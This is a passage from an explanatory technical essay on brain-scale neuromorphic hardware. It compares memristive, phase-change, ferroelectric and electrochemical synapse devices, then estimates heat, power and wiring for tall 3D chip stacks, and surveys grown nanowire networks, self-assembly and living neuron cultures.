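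If the rest of the machine is digital, converters also have to turn the column currents into numbers. *Memristor-based adaptive analog-to-digital conversion for efficient and accurate compute-in-memory* (Hong, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a design whose converters take up to 87.8% of the energy and 75.2% of the chip area. A crossbar that used no energy would save that design only about an eighth of its power. Hong and colleagues propose a converter built from memristive devices that would use about a fifteenth of the energy of existing ones, though they measured only an 8 by 8 array of the devices and simulated the converter. Hardware that communicates in pulses might avoid most of this overhead, because an artificial neuron that adds up current and fires at a threshold needs a comparator, which is much simpler than a converter.

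### Four ways to store a strength

Resistive memory is a thin oxide film between two metal electrodes. An initial voltage drives some oxygen atoms out of place, and the gaps they leave form a conducting filament. A reverse voltage breaks the filament and a forward voltage restores it. Partly breaking or restoring it gives intermediate levels of resistance. The film fits between metal layers above finished logic circuits, and SkyWater's stacked chip uses this kind of memory.

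Choi and colleagues made 32 by 32 crossbars without transistors on a four-inch wafer. About 95% of the 6,900 devices they sampled worked, meaning they conducted at least three times as well when on as when off. With the measured faults and noise included, the team's clothing simulation was 85.1% accurate, compared with 86.3% in software. Storing the synapses of a human cortex, at one device each, would take about 90 to 280 billion of these arrays. The team demonstrated stacking with three devices, one on each layer.

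Resistive memory's main weakness is that no two filaments are alike. Clémençon, Hirtzlin and colleagues say in *Resistive Memories* (2025) that this variation still limits practical use. In one of Choi's arrays, the voltage that switched devices on averaged 1.36 volts, with a standard deviation of 0.40 volts. Writing a device at 1.6 volts puts 0.8 volts on its neighbours, and if the thresholds follow a bell curve, about 8% of devices switch at or below that voltage. These thresholds came from slow voltage sweeps. Short pulses disturb neighbours less, so the team could still set devices one at a time, but it had to go back and correct some.

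Phase-change memory uses heat to change a material's conductance. A short, strong pulse melts a spot of the material, which cools into a poorly conducting glass, and a longer, gentler pulse lets it crystallise and conduct again. The conductance of the glass falls slowly with time, roughly as *t*^(−*ν*). Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, reduced this drift by adding a thin carbon layer that carries most of the reading current past the glass. In their later design the median *ν* was 0.006, so a cell would lose about 10% of its conductance between the first second and the end of the first year. With a *ν* of 0.1, which is common in ordinary cells, it would lose over 80%.

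Their 10 by 8 array calculated with an effective precision of more than five bits, compared with the usual three or four. The writing current is still too high. Melting starts at 50 to 90 microamperes, down from about 500 in a conventional cell, and crystallising takes about 900 nanoseconds. At one or two volts, a pulse of that current and length uses roughly 45 to 160 picojoules, and the target is less than one. Semiconductor Engineering also reports that heat from one cell can disturb the next.

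Ferroelectric devices use a crystal with a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse and that then stays reversed. When the crystal forms part of a transistor's gate, its polarisation determines how well the transistor conducts. Different regions of the crystal, called domains, reverse at different voltages, so the transistor can also have intermediate levels of conductance. Writing a level takes very little current. Shao's version has a channel deposited at room temperature and a gate processed at about 400 °C, just within the temperature limit for stacking.

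The most commonly used material, hafnium zirconium oxide, normally contains four crystal phases, and only one is ferroelectric. According to Lammers, that phase is hard to maintain. Smaller devices also contain fewer domains, which makes them more variable. Yoo and colleagues hope to get more than 1,024 levels from layered films in which each tiny unit of the crystal flips independently. The arrays built so far are simpler. Lammers reports a 16-kilobit memory in the metal layers of a 22-nanometre chip, and Silicon Semiconductor's *CEA Leti scales ferroelectric RAM to 22nm node* describes a later version with upright storage elements that take up less area. Both store only binary values, so neither shows how accurately a large ferroelectric array could multiply.

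Electrochemical devices work like small batteries. A voltage on a control terminal pushes ions through an electrolyte into a channel, changing how well the channel conducts, and a reverse voltage pulls them out. Yoo and colleagues cite devices with writing times of 20 nanoseconds, over 64 conductance levels, nearly equal steps when raising and lowering conductance, and more than a billion read-write events. Electrochemical devices come closest to the requirements for learning, although these figures may come from different devices.

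However, the arrays are small, and the control terminal needs its own wire. *Leveraging Non-Equilibrium ECRAM Dynamics for Short-Term Plasticity in Neuromorphic Circuits* (2026) cites an array of 20 by 20 devices. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) reports, from simulations based on single devices, that using its device would reduce accuracy on a demanding image task by only 0.08%. It also reports from these simulations that the device conducts so little that it would work in larger grids than phase-change or resistive devices.

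| Device | Recent array | Writes survived | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | 32 × 32 | 100,000 to 30 million full cycles | variation between filaments |
| Phase-change | 10 × 8 | 1 million | writing current and heat |
| Ferroelectric | 16 kilobits, digital | not compared | few domains in small devices, unstable crystal phase |
| Electrochemical | 20 × 20 | over 1 billion | no large arrays, an extra wire per device |

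### Learning in place

A circuit can store trained strengths by setting each device, then checking and correcting it until it is close enough. In Choi's arrays, one pulse and one check take about a millisecond, so a single pass over 1,024 devices takes just over a second. That is acceptable for loading a finished network, but too slow to repeat for every example a network learns from.

Gokmen and Vlasov proposed updating a whole grid of devices at once. Circuits send random pulses along the rows and columns, more often where the signal is stronger, and a device changes only when two pulses coincide. Ten pulses per update were enough in simulation. The scheme needs devices that barely respond to a single pulse, which has half the switching voltage, and that step up and down by equal amounts. If a step up is 1 and a step down is 0.8, a hundred of each raise the strength by 20 instead of cancelling.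 Phase-change devices are an extreme case because they can change gradually in only one direction. *Neural Network Training With Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements* (Onen, Gokmen and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that tolerates unequal steps.

In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using only downward steps. Each connection had two resistive devices, and a pulse of less than one volt weakened one device to strengthen the connection or the other to weaken it. They also avoided backpropagation, the standard training method, which sends errors backwards through the network. Instead, each layer learned from its own activity as signals passed forwards.

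With up to 8,064 devices and two layers, the two forward-only methods told apart four kinds of bear with 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same hardware. The trained networks stayed accurate for at least a month. Updates used 460 times less energy than the usual cycle of setting and checking.

Software outside the array still did much of the work. An ordinary network first reduced each picture to 32 numbers, and software then did the two-layer network's multiplications using conductances measured on the chip. When the chip did its own multiplications, in a single-layer network, the average accuracy was 69.5%, and software still calculated the updates. Devices whose conductance can only be stepped down also eventually reach the bottom of their range. In the endurance test, the team restored four devices to high conductance after every 5,000 pulses, for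 1.5 million pulses in all.

At one update a second, 1.5 million pulses would last 17 days. The phase-change device's million cycles would last 12 days, and the 30 million that Hong and colleagues report for a resistive device would last about a year. A billion cycles would last over 30 years. Skipping small updates, as Renaudineau and colleagues do, lengthens these times, and running the hardware faster than a brain shortens them.

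### Making new connections

The cortex also forms new synapses and removes old ones, which fixed connections with adjustable strengths don't reproduce. As mentioned earlier, Genoe estimated that adjustable wiring could dominate a circuit with more than about a hundred neurons. Semiconductor Engineering adds that the vias would then limit the circuit's size more than the transistors would. How well this expert estimate applies to cortex-like hardware depends on how far apart the newly connected neurons are.

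A crossbar can make a new connection by raising a conductance from zero if a device already sits at the crossing. At the density of the surgical fragment, a square millimetre of cortical surface would cover about 48,000 neurons. Connecting all of them to one another would take 2.3 billion devices, only about five times the number of synapses in that tissue. For a square centimetre, it would take about 500 times the number of synapses. Having a device ready for every possible connection is therefore practical within a small patch but not over longer distances.

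Machines that share wires have less trouble, because they can make a new connection by writing a new address into their memory tables.

### A transistor that responds to order

A chip might need fewer precise devices if we changed what its units compute. Kwabena Boahen, an engineer at Stanford, argues that dendrites recognise the order in which signals arrive, so a neuron fires if its inputs fire in the order A, B, C but not B, A, C. Stanford Bioengineering's *Kwabena Boahen Publishes Article on Synthetic Intelligence in Nature* summarises his 2022 proposal to place inputs in the right order along a dendrite instead of giving each a precise strength. His main aim is to send fewer signals and so produce less heat.

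In December 2023, the Stanford groups of Boahen and Philip Wong presented a device based on this idea at IEDM, a ferroelectric transistor with its gate split into three parts. Each pulse can flip the polarisation under its own part, which leaves a record of the pulses so far. StatNano (2023) reports that the transistor turned on only when microsecond-long pulses arrived in the correct order. *Dendrite-Inspired Multi-Gate FeFET for Spatiotemporal Sequence Discrimination in 3D Neuromorphic Systems* reports a hundredfold signal margin and says that the device uses an existing 28-nanometre process without changes.

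Three inputs can arrive in only six orders, whereas ten can arrive in 3.6 million, so the idea becomes powerful only when the gate has more parts. Adding parts raises the resistance, according to a news report reposted by technology24foryou (2023). The experiment showed that one transistor can detect a sequence, but not that a network of transistors can learn useful sequences. In Stanford Medicine's *Mind in the machine*, Wong calls stacking the devices an unanswered question, and Boahen estimates that a working chip is about a decade away.

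*Dendritic Computing with Multi-Gate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors* (Islam, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-gate device that imitates a different property of dendrites. Each gate transforms its own group of inputs before the transistor combines them, and the order in which the inputs arrive makes no difference. In simulation, a network of these devices matched an ordinary network's best accuracy on the clothing pictures, about 90%, with one-seventeenth as many adjustable strengths. The task is easy and the simulation left out leakage between gates, so this reduction may not carry over to larger networks.

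### Is ordinary memory good enough?

Most existing neuromorphic chips don't use any of these devices. The small cores that Bouvier and colleagues describe store synaptic strengths in digital memory, usually SRAM, which uses six transistors per cell. SRAM can be rewritten in about a nanosecond, stores exact values and practically never wears out, so it is better for learning than every device above except in size and idle power.

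SRAM would be small enough for a tall stack. A leading-edge SRAM cell occupies about 0.02 square micrometres. At one byte per synapse, the strengths under a square millimetre of cortex would fill 64 to 240 square millimetres of SRAM. That is 64 to 240 tiers, similar to the 80 to 160 the wiring needs, although real chips also need room for other circuits. Choi and colleagues estimate that a crossbar without transistors could be over 25 times denser than SRAM with four bits per strength, even counting the circuits around it. *NVM-in-Cache* (2025) proposes adding two resistive elements to each SRAM cell, which would roughly double its capacity.

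Idle power is a stronger reason to replace SRAM, which leaks current even when its contents aren't changing. If each cell leaks ten picowatts, storing a human cortex's synapses would take 7 to 23 kilowatts while the machine sat idle. Memristive devices keep their values without power, whether they are analogue or digital. Eight one-bit resistive cells, each with its own transistor, would fit in the area available for one synapse on an 80-tier stack if the wires were about 29 to 56 nanometres wide.

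Such cells would still wear out if they recorded every small change. Renaudineau and colleagues mention that a chip could avoid this by learning in SRAM or ferroelectric capacitors and copying the results into memristive devices from time to time. This would need a lot of extra memory. But if only a hundredth of the strengths were changing at any time, the SRAM could be a hundredth of the size, and its leakage would fall to between 70 and 230 watts.

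## Can a thick stack of circuits be powered and cooled?

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, including the current that idle SRAM leaks. Each tier added to a stack adds heat, but the outer faces through which heat escapes stay the same size. *CLIP-3D* (2026) models stacks in which a heat sink on top removes most of the heat, so heat builds up in the lower tiers. The peak temperature in these stacks depends as much on which tier each circuit sits on as on how much power the circuit draws.

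### The temperature inside a stack

Suppose a stack of thickness *L* produces heat evenly throughout, and a cooler touches only one face. No heat crosses the far face, and all of it crosses the cooled face, where the flux (power per unit of area) is *q*. The average flux inside the stack is therefore *q*/2. If the material has a thermal conductivity *k*, the far side is hotter than the cooled face by

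Δ*T* = *qL*/(2*k*)

A stack one millimetre thick, with 100 tiers that each produce one watt of heat per square centimetre, has a total heat flux of 100 watts per square centimetre, or a million watts per square metre. Silicon has a thermal conductivity of about 150 watts per metre per kelvin and the usual glassy insulator about 1.4, so 5 is a reasonable guess for a stack that contains a lot of insulator. The far side is then 1,000,000 × 0.001 / (2 × 5) = 100 °C hotter than the cooled face. If the cooled face is at 40 °C, the far side would be at 140 °C, which is too hot for ordinary logic.

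Doubling the number of tiers doubles both the heat flux and the thickness, so it quadruples the temperature rise. Cooling both faces cuts the rise to a quarter. One watt per square centimetre is very little for logic. The AI accelerator described earlier uses about 60, and a stack of 100 tiers like that would in theory be 6,000 °C hotter on the far side than on the cooled side.

The brain produces far less heat. *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (Karbowski, 2009) estimates from glucose use that human grey matter produces about 5.5 watts in 680 cubic centimetres, and cites an older figure of 7.8 watts. That is roughly 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, a hundred-thousandth of the 100-tier stack's power density. At the brain's power density, the same millimetre of material would warm by a thousandth of a degree.

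A chip would pack the cortex's wiring into a thinner layer, but at the brain's power of 20 watts this would hardly affect cooling. If an 80-tier stack with the cortex's area and a thickness of 0.4 millimetres used that much power, its far side would be only 0.004 °C warmer than its cooled face. With a cooler that can remove 100 watts per square centimetre, the same stack could use 200 kilowatts, and its far side would be 40 °C warmer than its cooled face. Tim Dettmers's claim that a silicon brain would overheat (discussed in a later section) is therefore true of this design only if the hardware uses about 10,000 times as much power as a brain.

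The stack's power draw depends on the energy per operation, how many units are active at once and how fast they run. Hardware as efficient as the brain would use the whole 200 kilowatts if it ran 10,000 times faster than the brain, the speed that Primavera and Shainline aim for. Idle power can also be large. Their room-temperature optical design might leak a nanowatt at every light detector, so a cortex's worth of synapses would draw 90 to 290 kilowatts before any neuron fired. The SRAM leakage estimated in the previous section is smaller, at 7 to 23 kilowatts, and would warm the 0.4-millimetre stack by only 1 to 5 °C.

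### Why memory stacks are taller

A 3D flash chip uses less than two watts per square centimetre even with hundreds of layers, because it reads or writes only a small part of its memory at a time. Extra layers therefore add capacity but hardly any heat. In a processor, however, a large share of the transistors on every tier can switch at once.

*A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) also distinguishes memory stacked on logic from logic stacked on logic. Memory tiers are generally cooler than the processor beneath them. With stacked logic, two or more hot tiers can sit in the same vertical column, and the main uncertainty is how much their hottest spots overlap. Designers can stagger these spots in a stack of two or three tiers, but in a stack of 80 they would soon run out of cool columns to put them in.

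*A3D-MoE* (2025) simulates a processor under 12 tiers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and finds that the memory restricts heat flow to the cooler on top. DRAM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away faster when hot, so it has to stay below 95 °C. In this design, that limit sets the maximum power of the whole system.

Imec simulated a similar arrangement for a study presented at the 2025 IEDM, placing four stacks of 12 DRAM dies directly on top of a GPU (the chip used in most AI accelerators). According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025), the simulated GPU reached 141.7 °C during AI training, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory sat beside it. Merging memory stacks, improving heat flow through the silicon, cooling both sides and slowing the GPU together lowered the peak to 70.8 °C. Halving the GPU's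 clock speed reduced its temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C but slowed training by 28%. Imec says the package would still do more work for its area than the side-by-side version. However, the design has only one hot tier, and it needed several changes combined to run about as cool as the side-by-side version.

### Where do the terawatts come from?

Kwabena Boahen, who proposed the sequence-detecting transistor described in the previous section, argues that hardware on the brain's scale needs both three-dimensional wiring and sparse signals. Boahen (2024), in *Scaling Knowledge Processing from 2D Chips to 3D Brains*, says that a computer's power grows with the square of its number of processors, while a brain's grows in proportion to its number of neurons. As a result, a brain with 86 billion neurons uses 25 watts instead of two terawatts, which is more than half of the world's average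 electricity consumption. (Some accounts of the argument give three terawatts, which makes no difference to what follows.)

The abstract doesn't show the calculation, but 25 watts times 86 billion is 2.15 terawatts. The quadratic curve reaches that figure if it and the linear curve both start at the same power for a single neuron, about 0.3 nanowatts. Nothing about real chips justifies that starting point. If the curves met at a million neurons instead, the quadratic one would reach only 2.15 megawatts at 86 billion neurons.

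The quadratic rule itself has a better basis. The supplement to *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence* (Boahen, 2022) assumes that wires take up most of the space, signaling uses most of the energy, and a signal's energy is proportional to the distance it travels. Each unit has its own output wire, which runs the full length of the chip. With *N* units, the total wire length, and so the energy, grows as *N*² on a flat chip and *N*^(3/2) in a solid block. The area and volume of the hardest networks to lay out grow at these same rates. For a small network of 256 units with 80 local connections each, the flat version needs 3.6 times as much wire as the solid one.

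A solid block is hard to cool, however, because its surface grows only in proportion to *N*. If a fixed share of the units signal, heat grows faster than the surface. Boahen concludes that the active share has to fall as 1/√*N*. Total energy then grows in proportion to *N*, as it does in the brain.

The supplement also gives constants of 0.1 micrometres for the spacing between wires and 100 femtojoules per millimetre for their energy use. With 86 billion units, the flat chip would cover 37 square kilometres and use about 37 kilowatts if every unit signalled once a second. To use two terawatts, every unit would have to signal 58 million times a second. With the same constants, a solid block would use about 0.1 watts, counting only the wires.

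The 37 kilowatts were also calculated as if every output crossed the whole chip, but most cortical connections are short, which *Making BREAD* (2018) lists among the brain's ways of saving energy. According to Boahen's supplement, sharing wires on a flat chip also saves energy once a network has more than about 200,000 units, and the energy used with shared wires then grows roughly as *N*^1.75 × log *N*. If this growth is extrapolated from the break-even point to 86 billion units, shared wires would use about a twelfth as much energy as dedicated ones.

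### Power estimates for shared and clustered designs

In *eBrainII*, Stathis, Sudarshan and colleagues (2019) designed, but did not build, a human-scale model of the cortex that uses both clustering and shared wires. The model has two million clusters of 100 units, each unit stands for 100 neurons, and each output pulse goes to 100 clusters. They estimate that with ordinary logic chips and custom stacked DRAM, it would use 3 kilowatts with a fifth of the clusters active and 15.3 kilowatts with all of them active. Their estimate for GPUs, scaled up from a smaller version, was 3 megawatts.

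This model has about two trillion connections, 45 to 145 times fewer than the human cortex has synapses. If power grew in proportion to the number of connections, a fully active version at the cortex's scale would use 0.7 to 2.2 megawatts, still about a millionth of two terawatts.

Measurements of older chips provide a check. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array* (2018) cites 941 picojoules per synaptic event for Neurogrid, a machine from Boahen's own laboratory, and 26 for TrueNorth. The table applies these figures to 90 to 290 trillion synapses that each receive one pulse a second. A larger machine would use more energy per event, because its signals would travel further.

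| Basis of the estimate | Power at human scale |
|---|---|
| Quadratic growth from a single neuron | 2 TW |
| GPUs, from Stathis and colleagues | 3 MW |
| Neurogrid's energy per event | 85 to 270 kW |
| Dedicated wires on a flat chip, with Boahen's constants | 37 kW (wires only) |
| Custom chips, from Stathis and colleagues | 3 to 15 kW |
| TrueNorth's energy per event | 2 to 8 kW |
| Human brain | 25 W |

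So flat hardware would probably need kilowatts to megawatts. That gap is still large and fits the more practical part of Boahen's abstract, which contrasts "megawatts in the cloud" with watts on a phone.

Long wires may not be the main cause of the gap. Boahen, in *3D Silicon Brains*, says that communicating a neuron's output takes 1,000 times as much energy as computing it. In the design by Stathis and colleagues, however, sending pulses between clusters moves 200 gigabytes a second, while reading and updating connection strengths moves 200 terabytes a second, 1,000 times as much. Moving a byte between chips uses more energy than reading it from nearby memory, but probably not 1,000 times more. For a clustered network, putting memory close to the arithmetic may therefore save more energy than shortening the long wires.

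The 1/√*N* rule also fits real brains poorly. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so by this rule each neuron should fire about 35 times less often. Karbowski estimates average rates of 6.2 pulses a second in mice and 1.7 in humans, a ratio of less than four. He infers these rates from glucose use, so they are rough, but their ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten to fit the rule.

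Overheating probably isn't what keeps the brain's activity low. In Karbowski's model, the deep human brain is only 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the blood that enters it, and axons could be at least ten times thinner before heat became dangerous. Blood vessels carry heat away from inside the tissue, whereas Boahen's rule assumes that it leaves through the surface. Engineers can also remove heat from inside a chip.

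### Taking heat out from the inside

The simplest way to cool the inside of a stack is to add metal posts that carry heat but no signals. If copper posts filled 5% of the area of the 100-tier stack, its average conductivity would rise from 5 to about 25 W/m·K, and it would heat up by 20 °C instead of 100 °C. *Fine Grain 3D Integration for Microarchitecture Design Through Cube Packing Exploration* (2025), which appears to be an older text posted recently, cites a simulation of a four-layer design in which such posts lowered the peak temperature from above 200 °C to 77 °C.

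Diamond conducts heat several times better than copper and doesn't conduct electricity, so it could replace some of the insulator. Makers usually grow it at temperatures that would destroy finished wiring, but a Stanford group has grown diamond films at about 400 °C. *Resolving the Thermal Labyrinth inside 3D-IC Stacks* (2026) uses measurements of real chip layers to model two stacked dies on a base of silicon, silicon carbide or diamond, with a hotspot of up to 1,000 watts per square centimetre. By a rough calculation, a hotspot at that maximum and half a millimetre across would heat thick silicon by about 17 °C, but good diamond by less than 2 °C.

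This helps much less in a tall stack that is hot everywhere, because the heat still has to cross all the other layers. If diamond sheets replaced half of the thickness, the remaining half would still cause a temperature rise of about 50 °C. Diamond posts with a conductivity of 1,000 would work better, reducing the rise to about 9 °C if they filled 5% of the area.

Liquid can remove much more heat. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford pumped water through fine channels etched into silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre with a temperature rise of 71 °C. Microsoft reported in 2025 that channels etched into the back of a GPU cut its maximum temperature rise by 65% in laboratory tests. Both results come from single chips cooled from the back.

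Putting channels inside the stack would help more, because the temperature rise grows with the square of the number of tiers between coolers. With a layer of channels after every ten tiers, each block would be 0.1 millimetres thick and its far side only 1 °C hotter than its cooled face, instead of 100 °C. The coolant would also warm as it flowed. But the vias, the vertical wires that carry signals between blocks, would have to run through the channel walls. If the walls were 50 micrometres high, the vias would have to be about five micrometres wide, and at most about 10,000 would fit in a square millimetre even if the walls left no gaps for water. Hardware with a separate wire for each axon would need far more than that, though hardware that shares its wires would need fewer.

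### Getting power in

At 0.7 volts, a stack that uses 100 watts per square centimetre draws about 140 amperes per square centimetre. If all of this current enters through one face, the current for the far tiers must pass through all the others. The formula for the temperature rise also gives the voltage drop, with electrical conductivity in place of thermal conductivity. With copper posts filling 1% of the area, the voltage would drop by only about a millivolt over the millimetre, and by the same amount on the return path. The joints between tiers would add to this, but carrying the current up the stack looks much easier than getting the heat out.

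Within each tier, power also has to spread sideways. On most chips, the power wires take up space in the same metal layers as the signal wires. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the transistors. The factory thins the wafer from behind until little silicon remains, then builds thick power wires on the back. In 2023, Intel reported that this reduced voltage dips on a test chip by more than 30% and allowed a 6% higher clock speed. Intel has since put the method into production.

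Thinning the silicon leaves less material to spread heat away from hotspots. Moving the power wires behind the transistors also helps a tall stack less than a single chip, because only one tier has its back to the outside. The other tiers would still need power posts through their neighbours, although each tier would have more of its front layers free for signals. A stack with the cortex's area would draw about 290,000 amperes at 200 kilowatts, but only 29 amperes at the brain's 20 watts.

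## Could the wiring be grown instead of printed?

An 80-tier stack with 15 metal layers per tier needs at least 1,200 rounds of lithography for its wires alone, and each round adds to the cost. Chemical growth can in principle fill a whole volume with wiring at once, as happens in a developing brain, but the designer loses control over where each wire goes.

### A drop of silver wires

The most studied grown circuits are nanowire networks. *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems* describes a typical way to make one. The team put a 20-microlitre drop of alcohol containing silver wires on a square centimetre of insulator. The wires, about 115 nanometres thick and 20 to 50 micrometres long, settled across one another at random, and the team then deposited gold electrodes on top.

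A thin polymer coating separates the metal cores where two wires cross. A voltage drives silver ions through the coating until they form a conductive filament (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*). Without the voltage, the filament dissolves within milliseconds to seconds, so the junction retains only the effects of recent signals. A strong current can also change the network permanently by burning a gap in a wire, where a new filament may form later.

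When a junction switches, it changes the voltages across the others. Sometimes a single path ends up carrying most of the current. *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) describes this as the network's lowest-power state.

These networks contain little wire. The drop in the recipe holds enough silver for about 17 metres of wire, or 0.17 metres per square millimetre. One metal layer of the simplified chip holds 60 times as much per square millimetre, and the cortex has about 12 kilometres of axon under each square millimetre of its surface.

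Published counts for flat networks don't support the claim by Caravelli and colleagues that growth gives a density of connections "far surpassing the limits of conventional top-down lithographic fabrication". *Self-organizing memristive nanowire networks with structural plasticity emulate biological neuronal circuits* (2019) reports about a million junctions per square millimetre, while a printed crossbar with a 100-nanometre pitch has 100 million. Even a million seems high. Straight wires with a total length of *l* millimetres, placed at random on a square millimetre, cross about *l*²/π times. The recipe above would give only about 9,000 crossings, so either the 2019 network had ten times as much wire or a million is an overestimate.

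Fan-out is also low. In *Nanowire networks' interconnection graphs from their photomicrographs*, Tau Anzoátegui, Diaz Schneider and colleagues (2026) used microscope images to map three silver networks of 26,000 to 77,000 wire segments, where each segment connected to an average of 3.2 to 3.65 others. A whole wire has more connections than a segment, because every crossing divides it. At the team's target density of 2,500 wires per square millimetre, each 70 micrometres long, a wire should cross about eight others. Some of those crossing wires don't touch, but images taken from above can't show which.

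A neuron in the human fragment has about 9,300 synapses. Adding more wires probably wouldn't give each wire that many connections, because long, stiff rods packed at random touch only about ten others each. Silver wires can bend, so they should touch somewhat more.

### Training what reads the network

Researchers can't adjust the junctions one by one, so they usually leave the network untrained and train only the step that interprets its output, a method called reservoir computing. A signal enters through one electrode, the network mixes it with traces of earlier signals, and other electrodes pick up several distorted versions. A computer then learns how much weight to give each reading.

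Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023), in *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, classified handwritten digits using a real nanowire network with 16 electrodes. They converted each picture's 784 pixels into a series of one-millisecond voltages, fed the series into one electrode and recorded the response at five others. An ordinary computer then multiplied the recordings by 39,200 trained weights to choose a digit.

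The system classified 93.4% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, or 91.6% when it used only one recording electrode. A linear classifier working directly on the pixels typically gets about 92%, and ordinary neural networks exceed 99%. The nanowires therefore seem to have added only about one percentage point. *Spoken Digit Classification by In-Materio Reservoir Computing with Neuromorphic Atomic Switch Networks* (2021) directly compared classification with and without its network's outputs and found a moderate gain.

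The network's memory was more useful in another of Zhu's experiments. The team fed the network sequences of digits, and the computer used the conductance measured during later digits to redraw an earlier one. The drawings got worse when the team replaced those measurements with readings that carried no memory.

Other experiments have covered spoken words, Braille characters and short time series. These tasks are small, and in all reservoir computing the learned weights are stored outside the network. Caravelli and colleagues also describe associative learning, in which feedback voltages strengthen useful paths until the network itself stores the association. How many associations one network can store is still unknown.

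### Four million neurons per square centimetre

*Deep Learning in Memristive Nanowire Networks* (Kendall, Pantone and Nino, 2020) proposes a much more ambitious design, in which a mat of coated nanowires lies over a silicon chip of artificial neurons. The wires would connect the neurons, and the coating would form a synapse wherever a wire touched an electrode. The paper projects four million neurons and 400 million synapses per square centimetre.

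The neuron figure depends on the silicon, not on the grown wiring. It is based on 25 square micrometres per neuron, which allows four million neurons per square centimetre. Human cortex has roughly five to eight million under the same area, so the projection comes close. But the design gives each neuron only 100 synapses, and the cortex has 100 to 370 times as many synapses per square centimetre as the design. Kendall and colleagues point out that a chip could have fewer neurons with more synapses each. With 9,300 synapses per neuron, a square centimetre would hold about 43,000 neurons.

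The mat would be ten wires thick, or about a micrometre, so its synapses would be denser by volume than the cortex's. Thickening the mat wouldn't by itself add synapses, because in this design the wires are effectively insulated from one another and synapses form only between wires and electrodes. The electrodes would also have to extend up through the mat.

Kendall and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, with idealised devices, and reached an error rate of 1.61% on handwritten digits. Their simulated layers had about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the 24 million they project for a full-sized chip. Zhu's physical network used seven of its 16 electrodes.

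All three authors had ties to Rain Neuromorphics, the company developing the design, and declared a financial interest. The company claims over ten million neurons per square centimetre in its Y Combinator profile, *Rain Neuromorphics*. In 2025, AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles* reported that the company, by then called Rain AI, had lost a $150 million funding round and was looking for a buyer. The failed round is weak evidence about whether the design is physically workable, but it makes a working version of this chip less likely in the near future.

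### Polymers, DNA and printing in three dimensions

Directed self-assembly gives the designer more control than a drop of wires does. A factory coats a wafer with molecules made of two kinds of plastic joined end to end. The two kinds repel each other, so when heated they separate into fine stripes or dots. A coarser printed pattern controls where they line up. This can sharpen or multiply printed lines, but the factory still has to repeat the process for every layer.

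DNA can carry more detailed instructions. Chemists design strands that fold into a chosen shape and hold other parts at specific points. In 2020, researchers used DNA trenches to line up carbon nanotubes about ten nanometres apart. 3D nanoprinting, which made the resin waveguides described earlier, can follow any path the designer chooses.

The values below are approximate and come from the best laboratory results, not from production.

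| Method | Finest spacing or feature | Faults | Size of the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed self-assembly | lines about 10 nm wide | a few to tens per cm² | a whole wafer, but only tens of nanometres thick |
| DNA-guided placement | about 10 nm apart | up to 5% of parts missing or misplaced | below a micrometre, unless the pattern repeats |
| 3D nanoprinting | about 100 nm | rarely reported per feature | millimetres to centimetres |

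Polymers have fault rates far above the 0.1 faults per square centimetre assumed earlier for a whole finished chip. DNA's fault rates are higher still, though a network that learns might tolerate them. DNA's main limit is the size of the non-repeating patterns it can form. Repeating patterns can grow into large crystals, but a pattern that varies from place to place needs a different set of strands for each place.

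Printing has the opposite problem. It can make large, irregular structures, but only slowly, because it draws them point by point. A cubic millimetre contains a trillion points at a spacing of 100 nanometres. At 100 million points a second, roughly the speed of the fastest research machines, printing them takes nearly three hours. The cortex's 600 cubic centimetres would take one machine about 190 years. Two hundred machines could do it in a year, but the result would be resin, which would still have to be turned into fine, insulated metal wires.

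### Growing neurons around the electronics

Living neurons each grow thousands of connections. Connecting electronics to them is harder, because electrodes in a dish usually touch only one surface of the tissue. A Princeton team led by Tian-Ming Fu and James Sturm instead built a flexible three-dimensional mesh of metal wires and electrodes and grew neurons through it. The work appeared in *Nature Electronics* in April 2026.

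The device holds about 70,000 neurons and dozens of electrodes, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Build a Living AI Device Using Real Brain Cells* (2026). With 50 electrodes, that would be 1,400 neurons per electrode. The team recorded from the culture for six months and used electrical pulses to strengthen or weaken connections. Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing* reports that the system correctly distinguished between paired pulse patterns that differed in either space or time, although a conventional algorithm had to interpret the neurons' activity.

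Fu says that the brain uses about a millionth of the power that AI systems use on similar tasks. That figure is for whole brains, not this device, which also needs nutrients, warmth and recording equipment. Telling two patterns apart is also a very simple task. In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that a flat culture of about 800,000 neurons had learned to play the video game *Pong* slightly better. That task is more complex, but still far below what small animals can do.

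Cultured neurons have other drawbacks as computer parts. Nobody can load trained connection strengths into them or copy what one culture has learned into another, and they can't run faster than ordinary neurons. Without blood vessels, oxygen reaches only a few tenths of a millimetre into dense tissue, so thicker blocks would need another way to deliver it. Artificial neurons that signal to living ones, such as the printed devices in Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, may improve the connection between tissue and electronics, but they don't solve these problems.

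### Can learning make up for disorder?

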